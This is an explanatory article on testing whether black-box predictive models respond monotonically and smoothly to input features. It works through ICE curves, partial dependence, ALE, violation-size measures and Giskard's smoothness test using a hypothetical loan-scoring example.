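# Testing whether a black-box model responds monotonically and smoothly to its input features

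## Black-box models and their response curves

A predictive model is a function that turns facts about a case into a number. A lender's model turns income, debts and job history into an approval score, and a hospital's turns age and tumour stage into a risk of death. In machine learning, an algorithm fits this function to past cases. People usually check the model's accuracy, which is how often or how closely its output matches the truth on cases that were not used to fit it. People who rely on these models also tend to expect a credit score not to fall when income rises, two nearly identical patients to get nearly identical risks, and a decision not to depend on only one input. Statisticians and computer scientists have developed quantitative tests for all of these expectations, many of which require only the ability to run the model.

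Each input variable of a model, such as income, is a feature, and one run of the model on a chosen input is a query. A black-box model is one that a tester can query but whose inner workings are unavailable or unreadable. Examples include a lender's private model behind a web interface and a model whose parameters are all public but number in the millions, too many for anyone to follow. *Automated Dependence Plots* (Inouye, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines a black-box model as a function f from which one can obtain pairs (x, f(x)), and deliberately does not assume that f is differentiable or even continuous. *Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2023) points out that a tester of such a model can only observe how the output responds to changes in the input.

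### Steps and slopes

Tree ensembles and neural networks are both common black boxes, and their outputs have quite different shapes.

A decision tree sends a case through a series of thresholds (whether income is above 35 thousand dollars, then whether age is above 30) until it lands in a leaf, and every case in the same leaf gets the same number. A tree ensemble combines many such trees. In boosting, each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it; in bagging, the trees are built independently and the ensemble averages them, as in a random forest. Adding or averaging step functions gives another step function. Suppose one tree adds 0.20 to the score above an income of 35 thousand dollars and another subtracts 0.05 above 55 thousand. As income rises, the score is flat up to 35 thousand, jumps by 0.20, stays flat until 55 thousand and drops by 0.05. A real ensemble may have thousands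 of thresholds, so the staircase can look like a curve from a distance, though nothing forces it to. *Greedy Function Approximation* (Friedman, 2001), which set out gradient boosting, notes that boosted trees have no explicit smoothness constraint and can fit arbitrarily sharp jumps.

A neural network passes weighted sums of the features through layers of simple functions. These functions are nearly always continuous, so the network's output is too, and a small enough change in income produces a small change in score. With large weights, however, the score can still rise almost as abruptly as a step, and it can rise and fall many times as income increases.

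The response curve of a tree ensemble has zero slope everywhere except at its jumps, where the slope is undefined. A tester who doesn't know what type of model is being tested therefore has to compare outputs at points some distance apart, and that distance affects which changes the comparison can detect.

### Why accuracy leaves the shape open

A model's response curve is its output as one feature varies. A test set contains only one point on each curve. For example, an evaluator compares the model's score for an applicant at her actual income with what happened later, but doesn't check what the score would have been if she earned ten thousand dollars more. Two models can therefore agree on every real applicant and disagree almost everywhere in between. Even a reversal in the curve that affects real cases barely changes the average error if it affects few of them.

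Inouye and colleagues trained a random forest, a gradient-boosted tree model and a deep neural network on data from German loan applications. All three had test accuracy close to 62%, so a lender would have no reason to prefer one on accuracy alone. For each model, they then looked across 100 applicants for the response curve that departed most from a steady rise or fall. The worst curves of the two tree models were nearly monotonic (they hardly ever reversed direction), while the network's was far from monotonic. Plots chosen in the usual way, by how much each curve varies, did not reveal the problem. This is good evidence that equally accurate models can have differently shaped response curves, but poor evidence that networks in general are worse behaved, because it covers only one dataset and one network, and 62% is not an impressive score.

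In *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025) used an automated tool to train up to about 20 models on each of 35 regression datasets, and kept those with an error within 5% of the best. They computed an average response curve for each of these models, put a confidence band around the mean of the curves, and measured how much of the best model's curve fell inside the band. On 15 of the 29 datasets with a coverage figure, less than 70% of the curve did. On data about forest fires, 21 of 22 models met the 5% cutoff, and only 14% of the best model's curve fell inside the band.

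Some of this mismatch probably arises because a band around a mean narrows as the number of models grows. A curve outside the band can also still slope in the right direction. But if accuracy determined the shape, models with nearly equal accuracy would have curves that lie close together, and on many of these datasets they do not.

### One curve per case, and their average

A hypothetical lender uses a model that gives each application an approval score between 0 and 1. A tester queries the model at seven incomes for each of three applicants, A, B and C, keeping the rest of each application unchanged.

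| Income (thousand dollars) | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Applicant B | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Applicant C | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.300 | 0.327 | 0.433 | 0.437 | 0.457 | 0.463 | 0.473 |

Each applicant's row is an individual conditional expectation curve, or ICE curve. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, introduced the name and the plot, which draws one such line for every case in a dataset. If rᵢ stands for all the other features of case i, the curve at income v is

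ICEᵢ(v) = f(v, rᵢ)

and the tester traces it by changing v while rᵢ stays put. Some authors call a single line of this kind a ceteris paribus curve, as *midr* (2025) does, from the Latin for "other things equal".

The bottom row of the table is the partial dependence of the score on income. It is older than ICE and comes from Friedman's 2001 paper. For n cases,

PD(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(v, rᵢ)

which is simply the average of the ICE curves at each value of v. It answers a population-level question, which *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) puts plainly: if everyone had this value of the feature, what would the model predict on average?

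Suppose the lender requires that a higher income never lower the score. The average score rises at every step, from 0.300 to 0.473, so the model passes a test of partial dependence. It fails a test of the ICE curves because C's score falls at every step but one, ending 0.20 lower than it began, and A's score dips between $40,000 and $50,000.

The average rises because the gains outweigh the losses. From 60 to 70 thousand, A gains 0.07 and B gains 0.01, while C loses 0.06. From 40 to 50 thousand, C's only gain, 0.02, cancels A's loss of 0.02, so B's gain of 0.01 raises the average. No individual loss is visible in the average at any step.

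Partial dependence is the average of the ICE curves, so if it falls between two incomes, at least one applicant's ICE curve must fall between them too. If it rises, any particular applicant's curve may still fall.

Friedman was aware of the limitation. *Greedy Function Approximation* presents the average as a useful summary when the shape of the curve does not depend too strongly on the other features. If the feature's contribution simply adds to those of the other features, all the ICE curves are parallel and the average has the same shape as each of them. The paper also suggests computing the curve for a few randomly chosen cases and comparing them with the average, which is essentially the ICE method.

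When features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another, the average curve can badly misrepresent individual observations. As a deliberately extreme example, Goldstein and colleagues generated 1,000 observations in which the outcome changes with an input X₂ at slope +5 when a third input is positive or zero and at slope −5 when it is negative. A boosted tree model learned this well, but its partial dependence on X₂ was almost flat, as though X₂ did not matter. The ICE plot showed one bundle of lines going up and another going down.

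They also found a pattern like applicant C's in real data. A small neural network predicted tasters' scores for about 5,000 Portuguese white wines from 11 chemical measurements. On average the predicted score rose with pH, but for many wines low in alcohol it fell at first and then rose. The data contained no wines in the region where this later rise occurred.

### What "all else fixed" means when features move together

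The wine result shows a problem with every curve above. On an applicant's ICE curve for income, only the point at her actual income is a real case. Goldstein and colleagues treat all the other points as extrapolations and recommend marking the real one on each curve. The problem would matter less if income were unrelated to the other features, because almost any income could then plausibly go with the rest of an application. In practice features are correlated, so changing one while holding the others fixed can create a case that will never occur.

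*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a medical model that includes both sex and pregnancy, where varying pregnancy independently of sex means evaluating pregnant men as often as pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) adds the example of retired children. In a study of wages, *TWICE* (2026), the features include age and tenure, so partial dependence requires predictions for young workers with long service. A lender's model might have to score a high earner who also draws income support. Other combinations are mathematically impossible. Loftus and colleagues mention population, GDP and GDP per capita, none of which can change while the other two stay fixed. A loan model that includes income, loan amount and the ratio of loan to income has the same problem, because raising income alone makes the ratio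 wrong.

Different types of model handle such inputs differently. Hooker and Mentch generated 200 points with two strongly correlated features (correlation 0.9), only one of which affected the outcome, and repeated the exercise 100 times with random forests and with neural networks. The forests were reliable where there were data. In the empty corners of the feature space, individual trees used averages from adjacent data, so the forest's output began to depend on the irrelevant feature. The networks' predictions in the empty regions varied widely between training runs, so a tester could find a reversal in one network that disappears after retraining on fresh data from the same source.

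Averaging predictions does not remove the errors a model makes where it has no training data. In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) simulated 50 datasets with two nearly identical features and an outcome equal to the first plus the square of the second, with some noise. Neural networks trained on these datasets explained about 97% of the variance, nearly all that the noise allowed, but on many of the 50 the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be of much use. Half or more of a partial dependence average can come from regions with no training examples.

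There are several ways to avoid querying impossible cases. All of them change the question.

The simplest is to average only over cases that actually have the feature value in question, so that the curve at 70 thousand dollars uses only applicants who earn about 70 thousand. Apley calls the result a marginal plot. Suppose, for this calculation only, that B actually earns 30 thousand dollars, A earns 50 and C earns 70. Their scores at those incomes are 0.12, 0.33 and 0.44, so the marginal plot rises, even though C's own score is falling at 70 thousand. The plot rises because C is a stronger applicant than A, and A than B, for reasons that may have nothing to do with income. *Greedy Function Approximation* had already warned that such an average mixes the feature's own effect with the effects of whatever accompanies it. As a result, a marginal plot can slope even for a feature that the model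 ignores.

Apley's own proposal is accumulated local effects, or ALE. The idea is to use real cases near each value, as the marginal plot does, but to average changes in their scores and not the scores themselves. The tester divides the range of the feature into intervals, with edges z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on. For each case in interval k, he queries the model at the two edges of that interval, with the case's other features unchanged, and takes the difference. He averages the differences within the interval, then adds up the averages from left to right:

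ALE(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(zₖ, rᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, rᵢ)] − constant

The outer sum runs over the intervals up to the one containing v, and the inner sum over the nₖ cases whose real value lies in interval k. The constant only shifts the curve so that its average over the data is zero.

With the same assumed incomes and intervals of 20–40, 40–60 and 60–80 thousand dollars, each interval holds one applicant. B's prediction changes by 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 across the first interval, A's by 0.45 − 0.35 = 0.10 across the second, and C's by 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 across the third. Starting from zero at 20, the accumulated curve is 0.30 at 40, 0.40 at 60 and 0.30 at 80, before subtracting the constant of 0.33. ALE falls in the top interval, where partial dependence and the marginal plot both rise, because C is the only applicant in that interval. If A and C exchanged incomes, the fall would move to the middle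 interval.

ALE also takes only two queries per case, regardless of the number of intervals. Partial dependence takes one query per case for every grid point, so with 50 grid points it takes 25 times as many queries as ALE. Because each ALE difference compares a case with itself, the contributions of the other features cancel out where effects are additive. In Apley's simulations, the ALE curves stayed close to the true effects in all 50 runs.

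ALE is still an average, so two applicants with opposite effects in the same interval would cancel out, as they do in partial dependence. Apley also describes a case where neither summary is clearly right. If the model is the product x₁x₂ of two correlated, normally distributed features, partial dependence on x₁ is flat, and ALE is a parabola whose height is proportional to the correlation. The effect of x₁ is positive when x₂ is positive and negative when x₂ is negative, so no single curve can represent it.

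Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) broke down the errors of both estimates in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* and found that ALE is especially sensitive to sample size, probably because each interval uses only its own share of the data. A dip in an ALE curve that rests on only a few cases may therefore be sampling error, and one that rests on a single case, as above, is even more suspect.

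Loftus and colleagues instead use a total dependence plot, which also changes any other features that the chosen feature would change in reality. This requires a causal model of the features, which the tester must assume or estimate. In their example, parental income P raises school funding F (roughly as 2P³), and a graduate's starting salary is F − P², plus noise. If funding is held fixed, higher parental income lowers the salary. If funding changes with income, the salary is roughly 2P³ − P², which rises once P exceeds one third. Loftus and colleagues also prove that partial dependence, on data from the same causal model, shows the direct effect, with funding held fixed.

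The curve a test should use depends on what the lender has promised. "People who earn more get higher scores" is a claim about the population, and a marginal plot is enough to test it. "If your income goes up, your score will go up" is a claim about an applicant's future, in which a raise may lead to a bigger mortgage, so testing it requires a total dependence curve. "Between two applications that differ only in income, the higher income never scores lower" is a claim about the function itself, and only the ICE curves test it directly. Most people seem to mean this last promise when they ask whether a model is monotone.

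Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reached a similar view about Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features. They ranked features for loan applicants in two ways, one that changed inputs regardless of their correlations and one that respected the correlations. They then set the top-ranked features to their average values one after another. The first ranking lowered the predicted risk of default far more, because the second gave credit to correlated features that the model hardly used. They found the second method justified when the aim is to discover something about the world, such as which genes drive a drug response. Their experiments tested attributions, but the distinction between studying a model and studying the data behind it also applies to response curves.

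ICE curves can still include impossible applicants, such as a high earner on income support. Wherever it occurs, a violation (a pair of inputs that differ only in the tested feature and come out in the wrong order) shows that the model is not monotonic, but one that involves such an applicant may never affect anybody. Hooker and Mentch suggest drawing each ICE curve as a solid line only over values that are plausible given the case's other features. They warn against averaging the solid parts, because different cases would enter and leave the average along the curve, and the differences between them would look like an effect of the feature. Finding the plausible range requires estimating how the features vary together, which is hard to get right with many features. Inouye and colleagues used a simple bell-curve model of the data and cut off their plots where the density fell below a threshold.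 They also note that testers sometimes want to go outside the data to find out how a model treats rare, confusing or hostile inputs.

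## Monotonicity and the size of its violations

A lender who promises that a higher income never lowers the score of an otherwise identical application is making a claim about every pair of such applications. If v and v′ are two incomes and r stands for all the other features, the claim is

f(v, r) ≤ f(v′, r) whenever v ≤ v′, for every r

A model is monotone in income if this holds. For a feature that should lower the score, such as existing debt, the inequality between the outputs reverses. A single pair in the wrong order disproves monotonicity, so applicant C's falling score shows that the example model is not monotone.

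### Several features, averages and slopes

Lenders usually have expectations about more than one feature. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, state the requirement for a whole list of features at once. If s and s′ are two sets of values for the listed features, and s′ is at least as high in every one of them, then

f(s, r) ≤ f(s′, r)

Testing several features together is mostly no stricter than testing them one at a time. Suppose an applicant's income rises from $30,000 to $40,000 and their time in the job from two years to five. If the model is monotone in each feature, the score can't fall when income rises, and it can't fall when time in the job then rises too. This argument relies on an applicant with the new income and the old time in the job, so it fails only where such in-between combinations are impossible. But violations can add up, so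 a fall of 0.02 from each feature may become a fall of 0.04 when both change.

Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, call the one-feature definition weak monotonicity. Their strong version lets the other features differ in any way. If a lender's model is strongly monotone in income, two applicants with the same income must get equal scores, because each earns at least as much as the other and so must score at least as high. The model therefore ignores everything except income. Hardly any lender wants that, and most authors who write "monotone" mean the weak version.

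Neither version compares one feature with another. Chen and Ye describe a model that predicts default from the number of payments 30 to 59 days late and the number more than 60 days late. The predicted risk rises with each count, so the model passes every single-feature test of monotonicity. Yet the risk is 0.5 for a borrower with one late payment of each kind and 0.4 for a borrower with two payments more than 60 days late. The first borrower could therefore lower their predicted risk by leaving the more recent debt unpaid for another month. Chen and Ye call the missing requirement pairwise monotonicity, which here means that one more payment over 60 days late should raise the risk at least as much as one more payment 30 to 59 days late.

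Monotonicity on average replaces the model's output with its partial dependence:

PD(v) ≤ PD(v′) whenever v ≤ v′

The example model meets this condition despite C's losses.

Local monotonicity concerns the slope at one point. For feature j, the condition is

∂f/∂xⱼ ≥ 0 at (v, r)

A differentiable model is monotone if its slope is never negative, so Chen and Ye look for the smallest slope. Any tree ensemble would pass this check, because its curves are flat between jumps, so the tester has to pick a step h and check that f(v + h, r) − f(v, r) ≥ 0. For applicant A, a step of 10 thousand dollars detects the dip that starts at 40 thousand, but a step of 20 thousand misses it, and A passes from every starting income in the table.

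### Decisions, scores and flat stretches

Many models return only a decision. Suppose the lender approves every application that scores 0.50 or more. A is approved at 70 and 80 thousand dollars but not at any lower income, so A's decisions are monotone even though A's score is not. C is approved up to 60 thousand and turned down above that, so C's decisions are not monotone. With a cut-off of 0.34, the dip in A's score makes A's decisions non-monotone too, because A is approved at 40 thousand, turned down at 50 and approved again at 60.

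If a model's score is monotone, its decisions are monotone at any cut-off. Monotone decisions guarantee a monotone score only if they hold at every possible cut-off, because a fall in the score changes the decision only when it crosses the cut-off in use. A tester who sees only decisions can therefore find reversals in the score but can't rule them out.

The definition also works for more than two labels, provided they have an order. Sharma and Wehrheim give an example with four labels (no loan, low, medium and high), which also shows that a model can fit monotone training data perfectly without being monotone. In their data on five past customers, the loan never shrinks as the duration of the customer's contract grows. A small decision tree classifies all five correctly, but for a childless customer with an income of 30 thousand dollars it predicts a high loan at a contract duration of 9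 and a medium one at 10.

All these definitions use ≤, so they allow flat stretches. With a strict inequality, every tree ensemble would fail. But ≤ also means that a model that ignores income is monotone in income, both upwards and downwards. A lender who wants income to affect the prediction needs a separate test for that.

### How far a curve departs from monotone

Applicants A and C both violate the lender's requirement, but A's score falls by 0.02 at a single step, while C's falls by 0.20 over the whole range. The table gives several measures of this difference, all computed from each applicant's seven scores.

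| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation | yes | no | yes |
| Violating pairs, out of 21 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.96 | 1.00 | −0.96 |
| Largest reversal | 0.02 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Net change ÷ total variation | 0.90 | 1.00 | −0.83 |
| Distance to nearest rising curve (root mean square) | 0.005 | 0 | 0.070 |
| Scores that must change, out of 7 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Seven incomes make 21 pairs, and the simplest measure of how often monotonicity fails is the share of those pairs whose scores are in the wrong order. Rank correlation gives much the same information. When there are no ties, Kendall's rank correlation is 1 minus twice the share of violating pairs, which gives 0.90 for A and −0.90 for C. Spearman's is the ordinary correlation between the income ranks and the score ranks. None of these three measures depends on the size of a fall. If A scored 0.29 instead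 of 0.33 at 50 thousand dollars, the dip would be three times as deep, but all three would stay the same.

**Depth.** The largest reversal is the biggest fall between any lower and any higher value of the feature:

max over v < v′ of f(v, r) − f(v′, r), or 0 if there is no fall

The formula needs to cover all pairs because comparing only neighbouring incomes can understate the loss. C's largest fall between neighbouring incomes is only 0.07, about a third of the real loss. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) applies the same measure to a different kind of curve and criticises earlier work for comparing only neighbouring points, which misses violations that build up over a longer range. Tolerances can cause the same problem, since a tester who ignores any single step down of less than 0.03 will pass a curve that falls by 0.01 twenty times in a row.

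**Total variation.** This is the sum of all the movements of a curve, up and down, without their signs. A's score rises by 0.40 in total and falls by 0.02, so its total variation is 0.42 and its net change 0.38. B's score only rises, by 0.34. C's rises by 0.02 and falls by 0.22, for a total variation of 0.24 and a net change of −0.20. Dividing net change by total variation gives

A: 0.38 / 0.42 = 0.90; B: 0.34 / 0.34 = 1; C: −0.20 / 0.24 = −0.83

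The ratio is 1 for a curve that never falls and −1 for one that never rises. For a completely flat curve it is undefined (0/0), so the tester has to decide what to report.

The sign is easy to lose. Davydov and Zitikis (2017), in *Quantifying non-monotonicity of functions and the lack of positivity in signed measures*, define an index of lack of increase, which is the total of the falls, and an index of lack of decrease, which is the total of the rises. Their index of lack of monotonicity, which accepts either direction, is twice the smaller of the two. For A and C alike, that is 2 × 0.02 = 0.04, so the index can't tell the applicants apart. Davydov and Zitikis recommend dividing by total variation, because comparing curves that move by different amounts is otherwise not meaningful. The normalised index is

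1 − |net change| / total variation

which is 0.10 for A and 0.17 for C. Now C looks slightly worse, but only because C's curve moves less overall. If C's small rise between 40 and 50 thousand were a flat stretch, C's score would never rise at all and the index would be zero, a perfect result and a better one than A's. An index of this sort suits a tester who has no idea which way a feature should work. A lender who does know should use the signed ratio or the total of the falls.

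Total variation also adds up small wiggles. If a curve rises by 0.60 in total and falls by 0.20, the ratio is 0.40/0.80 = 0.5 whether the fall is a single drop of 0.20 or a hundred dips of 0.002, though the largest reversal may be a hundred times smaller in the second case. Random noise makes this worse. Chen, Davydov and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the index of increase via balancing deterministic and random data*, use an index that measures the share of all movement that is upward (0.95 for A, 0.08 for C). When they added random errors to four functions sampled at 10,000 points, the index was almost exactly one half for all of them, including two that were monotone. Most black-box models always return the same output for the same input, and for them a finer grid only improves the estimate. If the outputs vary from run to run, a finer grid makes the estimate worse unless the tester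 first averages groups of neighbouring outputs.

**Distance to a monotone curve.** Another approach is to ask how much a curve would have to change to become monotone. Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing values g₁ ≤ g₂ ≤ … that minimise the sum of squared differences from the curve,

Σₖ (f(vₖ, r) − gₖ)²

*Adaptive Monotone Shrinkage for Regression* (2015) describes the standard algorithm, pool adjacent violators, for a decreasing order. For an increasing order, the algorithm moves along the curve until a value is lower than the one before, replaces both with their average, checks whether the average conflicts with earlier values, and continues. On A's curve, it replaces both 0.35 and 0.33 with 0.34 and stops. On C's curve, it ends up merging all seven values into their mean, 0.52, so the nondecreasing curve closest to C's is a flat line. The root-mean-square distance between the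 original and fitted curves is about 0.005 for A and 0.070 for C.

Other definitions of distance give different answers. If distance means the largest gap at any one income, it is always half the largest reversal, because the best rising curve runs halfway between the two ends of the fall. *Directed Isoperimetry and Monotonicity Testing* (2024), a theoretical paper, defines a family of distances for functions of many features and builds its test on the one that uses squared differences. *Isoperimetric Inequalities for Real-Valued Functions with Applications to Monotonicity Testing* (Black, Kalemaj and Raskhodnikova, 2020) uses the smallest share of inputs whose outputs would have to change, by any amount, to make the function monotone. That share is one score in seven for A's curve and five in seven for C's.

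A model can have few violating pairs even when many of its inputs would need new outputs to make it monotone. Suppose a model has 20 yes-or-no features and its output should rise with the first, but it outputs 1 minus that feature. Among pairs of inputs that differ in a single feature, only the 5% that differ in the first violate monotonicity. Yet half of all inputs would need a new output to make the model monotone. Black and colleagues use this function as a hard case for testers, and it is a good reason to report violation rates for each feature. They also note that, for some functions with r distinct output values, turning the output into a yes or no at any single cut-off preserves at most 1/r of the distance to monotonicity, measured as the share of inputs that need new outputs. When r is large, the yes-or-no decisions can therefore hide nearly all of a model's non-monotonicity.

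If the lender converts probabilities to log-odds, the sizes of the violations change, but not whether a curve is monotone or how many of its pairs are in the wrong order. A fall from 0.35 to 0.33 and a fall from 0.03 to 0.01 are both 0.02 in probability, but in log-odds the second is about twelve times as large. Log-odds are probably the better guide when the output is the risk of a rare event.

### From single curves to a whole model

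In the loan example, 21 of the 63 pairs across the three applicants are in the wrong order, and two of the three applicants have at least one violation. The violation rate is 33% counted by pairs and 67% counted by applicants, so a rate means little unless the tester says what was counted.

Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues (2025), in *Talking Trees*, use a per-case measure, the Normalized Monotonicity Index (NMI), based on ICE curves:

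NMI = (cases without a violation − cases with one) / all cases

The score equals 1 minus twice the share of cases with a violation, so it runs from 1, when no case has one, to −1, when every case does. Any move in the wrong direction counts as a violation, however small, but a flat stretch does not. The loan model has violations in two of its three cases, so its score is (1 − 2)/3 = −0.33.

Because each case contributes only a yes or a no, A's dip of 0.02 counts as much as C's loss of 0.20, and would even if it were 0.0001. Removing A's dip would raise the index from −0.33 to 0.33, whereas halving every fall on C's curve would not change it. A developer who tunes a model to this index therefore has reason to fix the trivial dips first, but none to shrink a large reversal unless it can be removed completely.

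Yakushev and colleagues estimated the index from 100 test cases with 100 sampled feature values each, and averaged it over the features with an expected direction. Ordinary decision trees scored between 0.83 on heart disease data (violations in roughly 9% of cases) and 0.00 on loan defaults (roughly 50%). Trees built by the language model GPT-5, which was instructed to maximise the index, scored 0.99 or 1.00 on all four datasets. Boosted trees with built-in monotonicity constraints, which score 1.00 by design, did the same. The results show that unconstrained trees often violate the expected order, but not whether the violations were large enough to notice.

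Rates vary just as widely in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (2025), which reports violations at between 0.61% and 35.45% of 10,000 random points for ten tree ensembles. An overall rate can also hide differences between groups. In *Responsiveness Verification* (2025), a model of patients' need for an organ transplant violated monotonicity for 99.9% of patients under 39, 12% of those aged 40 to 59 and 74% of those over 60, under at least one of several assumptions about how a patient's features could change.

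It seems best to report both the frequency and the size of violations. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) reports the largest violation and the share of violating pairs, broken down by how the pairs were chosen. Its models trained with a penalty for violations still put about 35% of all tested pairs in the wrong order. Another option is to add up squared falls, as Chen and Ye do with negative slopes when they train their models. C's falls total 11 times A's, but the sum of their squares is 28 times A's because steep falls dominate a sum of squares.

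### Other things called monotonicity

Researchers also use the name monotonicity for a different measure, which grades explanations of models. An attribution is a number for how much a feature contributed to a prediction. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020) defines monotonicity as the Spearman correlation between the absolute size of each feature's attribution and the prediction error expected if that feature's value were unknown. A high score means that the explanation ranks the features correctly. Because the formula drops the signs, an explanation for applicant C that correctly ranks income first could score a perfect 1 even though income pushes C's score the wrong way.

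Even within this field, "monotonicity" refers to several formulas. Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024), in *BEExAI*, add features to a blank input in order of their attributions and measure the share of steps at which the size of the change in output follows the expected order. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) compares how much the outputs for two inputs change when the same features are reset to a baseline. *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (2023) comes closer to the monotonicity of the model itself. It says that if the model is monotone in a feature, the feature's attribution should rise with its value. This is still a requirement on the explanation, and it assumes that the model is monotone.

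Monotonicity means something different for a learning curve, which plots a learning method's performance against the amount of training data. The curve is monotone if more data never makes performance worse. Yan and colleagues found that about 14% of the learning curves in their database significantly violated this rule or a related one about diminishing returns. The figure for decision trees was only 1.5%, although single trees violated the expected order in up to half of the cases in *Talking Trees*. The datasets differ, but a method that reliably improves with more data can evidently still produce models whose scores fall when they should rise.

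## Smoothness and how roughness is measured

Applicant B's score never falls as income rises, so B's curve passes every test of monotonicity. But the score rises by 0.28 between $30,000 and $40,000 and by only 0.06 over the rest of the range. Two applicants like B with nearly equal incomes might therefore get very different scores, and most people would not call such a model smooth. Whether B's curve is technically smooth depends on the definition, and at least four are in use.

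### Four meanings of "smooth"

The weakest is continuity. A response curve is continuous if a small enough change in the feature always produces as small a change in output as one likes:

f(x + h) → f(x) as h → 0

A continuous curve can still be extremely steep. The Lipschitz constant puts a number on the steepness. It is the smallest L for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · |x − x′| for every x and x′

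so no two points on the curve have a slope between them steeper than L. People who study neural networks often mean this: Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, measure a network's smoothness by its Lipschitz constant.

Statisticians who fit curves to data more often want the slope to change slowly. They measure roughness by squaring the second derivative (the rate at which the slope changes) and adding it up over the range:

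R = ∫ f″(x)² dx

Someone who calls a plotted curve smooth may mean only that it rarely changes direction. A tester can measure this by counting how often the differences f(vₖ₊₁) − f(vₖ) between neighbouring grid points switch sign, skipping zeros.

A curve can be smooth in one sense and not in another, as these functions show for x between 0 and 1.

| Function | Continuous | Lipschitz constant | R | Changes of direction |
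|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 | no | infinite | infinite | 0 |
| √x | yes | infinite | infinite | 0 |
| V shape with slopes −1 and +1 | yes | 1 | infinite | 1 |
| 100x | yes | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| x² | yes | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.001 sin(10πx) | yes | 0.03 | 0.5 | 10 |

The square root is continuous, but its slope grows without limit near zero. The V's slope is bounded but jumps at the corner, as it does in the curves of many neural networks. The line 100x is very steep but has no roughness. The tiny sine wave changes direction ten times, yet its R is one eighth that of x², which never changes direction.

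Like the step, any tree ensemble whose output varies with the feature is discontinuous and has infinite L and R, so only the count of turns distinguishes one ensemble from another. A tester who samples derivatives at random points will instead conclude that the ensemble is perfectly smooth, because the curve is flat between jumps. Comparing outputs on a grid avoids both extremes.

### The smoothness test in Giskard

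Giskard, a company that makes testing software for machine learning, offers a test of this kind, which Giskard's *Stability tests* documents. The tester names a feature. The software draws cases from the dataset (100 by default), builds a grid of feature values (50 by default) and runs the model along it. From the resulting outputs y it computes

S(y) = (1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ₋₁ − 2yᵢ + yᵢ₊₁)²

The expression in brackets is a second difference, which is the change over one grid step minus the change over the step before. It is zero when three neighbouring outputs lie on a straight line. The software then divides S(y) by the same score for a reference curve that the tester supplies, or by 1 if the tester supplies none. It takes the logarithm of the result and fails the model if this is above a threshold, which is 2 by default.

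In the loan example, A's score changes by 0.08, 0.07, −0.02, 0.12, 0.07 and 0.06 over the six steps. The second differences are −0.01, −0.09, 0.14, −0.05 and −0.01, and their squares sum to 0.0304. The same calculation for B and C gives the second row of this table.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steepest measured slope, per thousand dollars | 0.012 | 0.028 | 0.007 |
| Sum of squared second differences | 0.0304 | 0.1405 | 0.0112 |
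| The same sum in log-odds | 0.59 | 4.30 | 0.18 |
| The sum divided by squared total variation | 0.17 | 1.22 | 0.19 |
| Changes of direction | 2 | 0 | 2 |

B is perfectly monotone but has the roughest curve. Nearly all of its roughness comes from one big rise, which produces second differences of 0.26 where it starts and −0.27 where it ends. C's curve runs the wrong way but is the smoothest, losing 0.20 in small, fairly even steps. Neither test can replace the other, because a lender would prefer C's curve after testing only smoothness and B's after testing only monotonicity.

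C scores well partly because its curve moves less than A's. If each roughness score is divided by the square of the curve's total variation, C scores slightly rougher than A. The Latte software library makes a similar correction in its smoothness score, which divides second-order changes by first-order ones so that the units of the output cancel.

A worse problem is that, under Giskard's default settings, no model that outputs probabilities can fail without a reference curve, not even one that flips between 0 and 1 at every grid point. Second differences of probabilities can't exceed 2 in magnitude, so S(y) can't exceed 4. The logarithm of 4 is 1.39 in natural logs and 0.60 in base 10, both below the threshold of 2. If the lender reports the same scores as percentages, S(y) becomes 10,000 times as large. B's S(y) is then about 281, so B fails with either logarithm, while A and C fail with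 natural logs but pass in base 10.

Dividing a curve's roughness by that of a reference curve removes the dependence on output units, provided that both curves use the same ones. A sensible reference might be the same applicant's curve from the model already in use. A straight line won't work because its roughness is zero, which would make the ratio infinite. The base of the logarithm still matters, and the documentation doesn't specify it, mentioning only a "log value". A threshold of 2 allows a curve to be about 7 times as rough as the reference in natural logs and 100 times as rough in base 10. With C's curve as the reference, B's ratio is 12.5, which fails in natural logs and passes in base 10.

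Giskard's *Releases* lists the test as an addition in version 2.10.0 of the software, along with a test of monotonicity. The company has since moved to testing language models and no longer develops features for tabular models, according to a notice in its *Tabular ML, predictive NLP, and computer vision*. Testers can easily program the formula themselves, though, and choose better defaults.

### Units, output scales and grids

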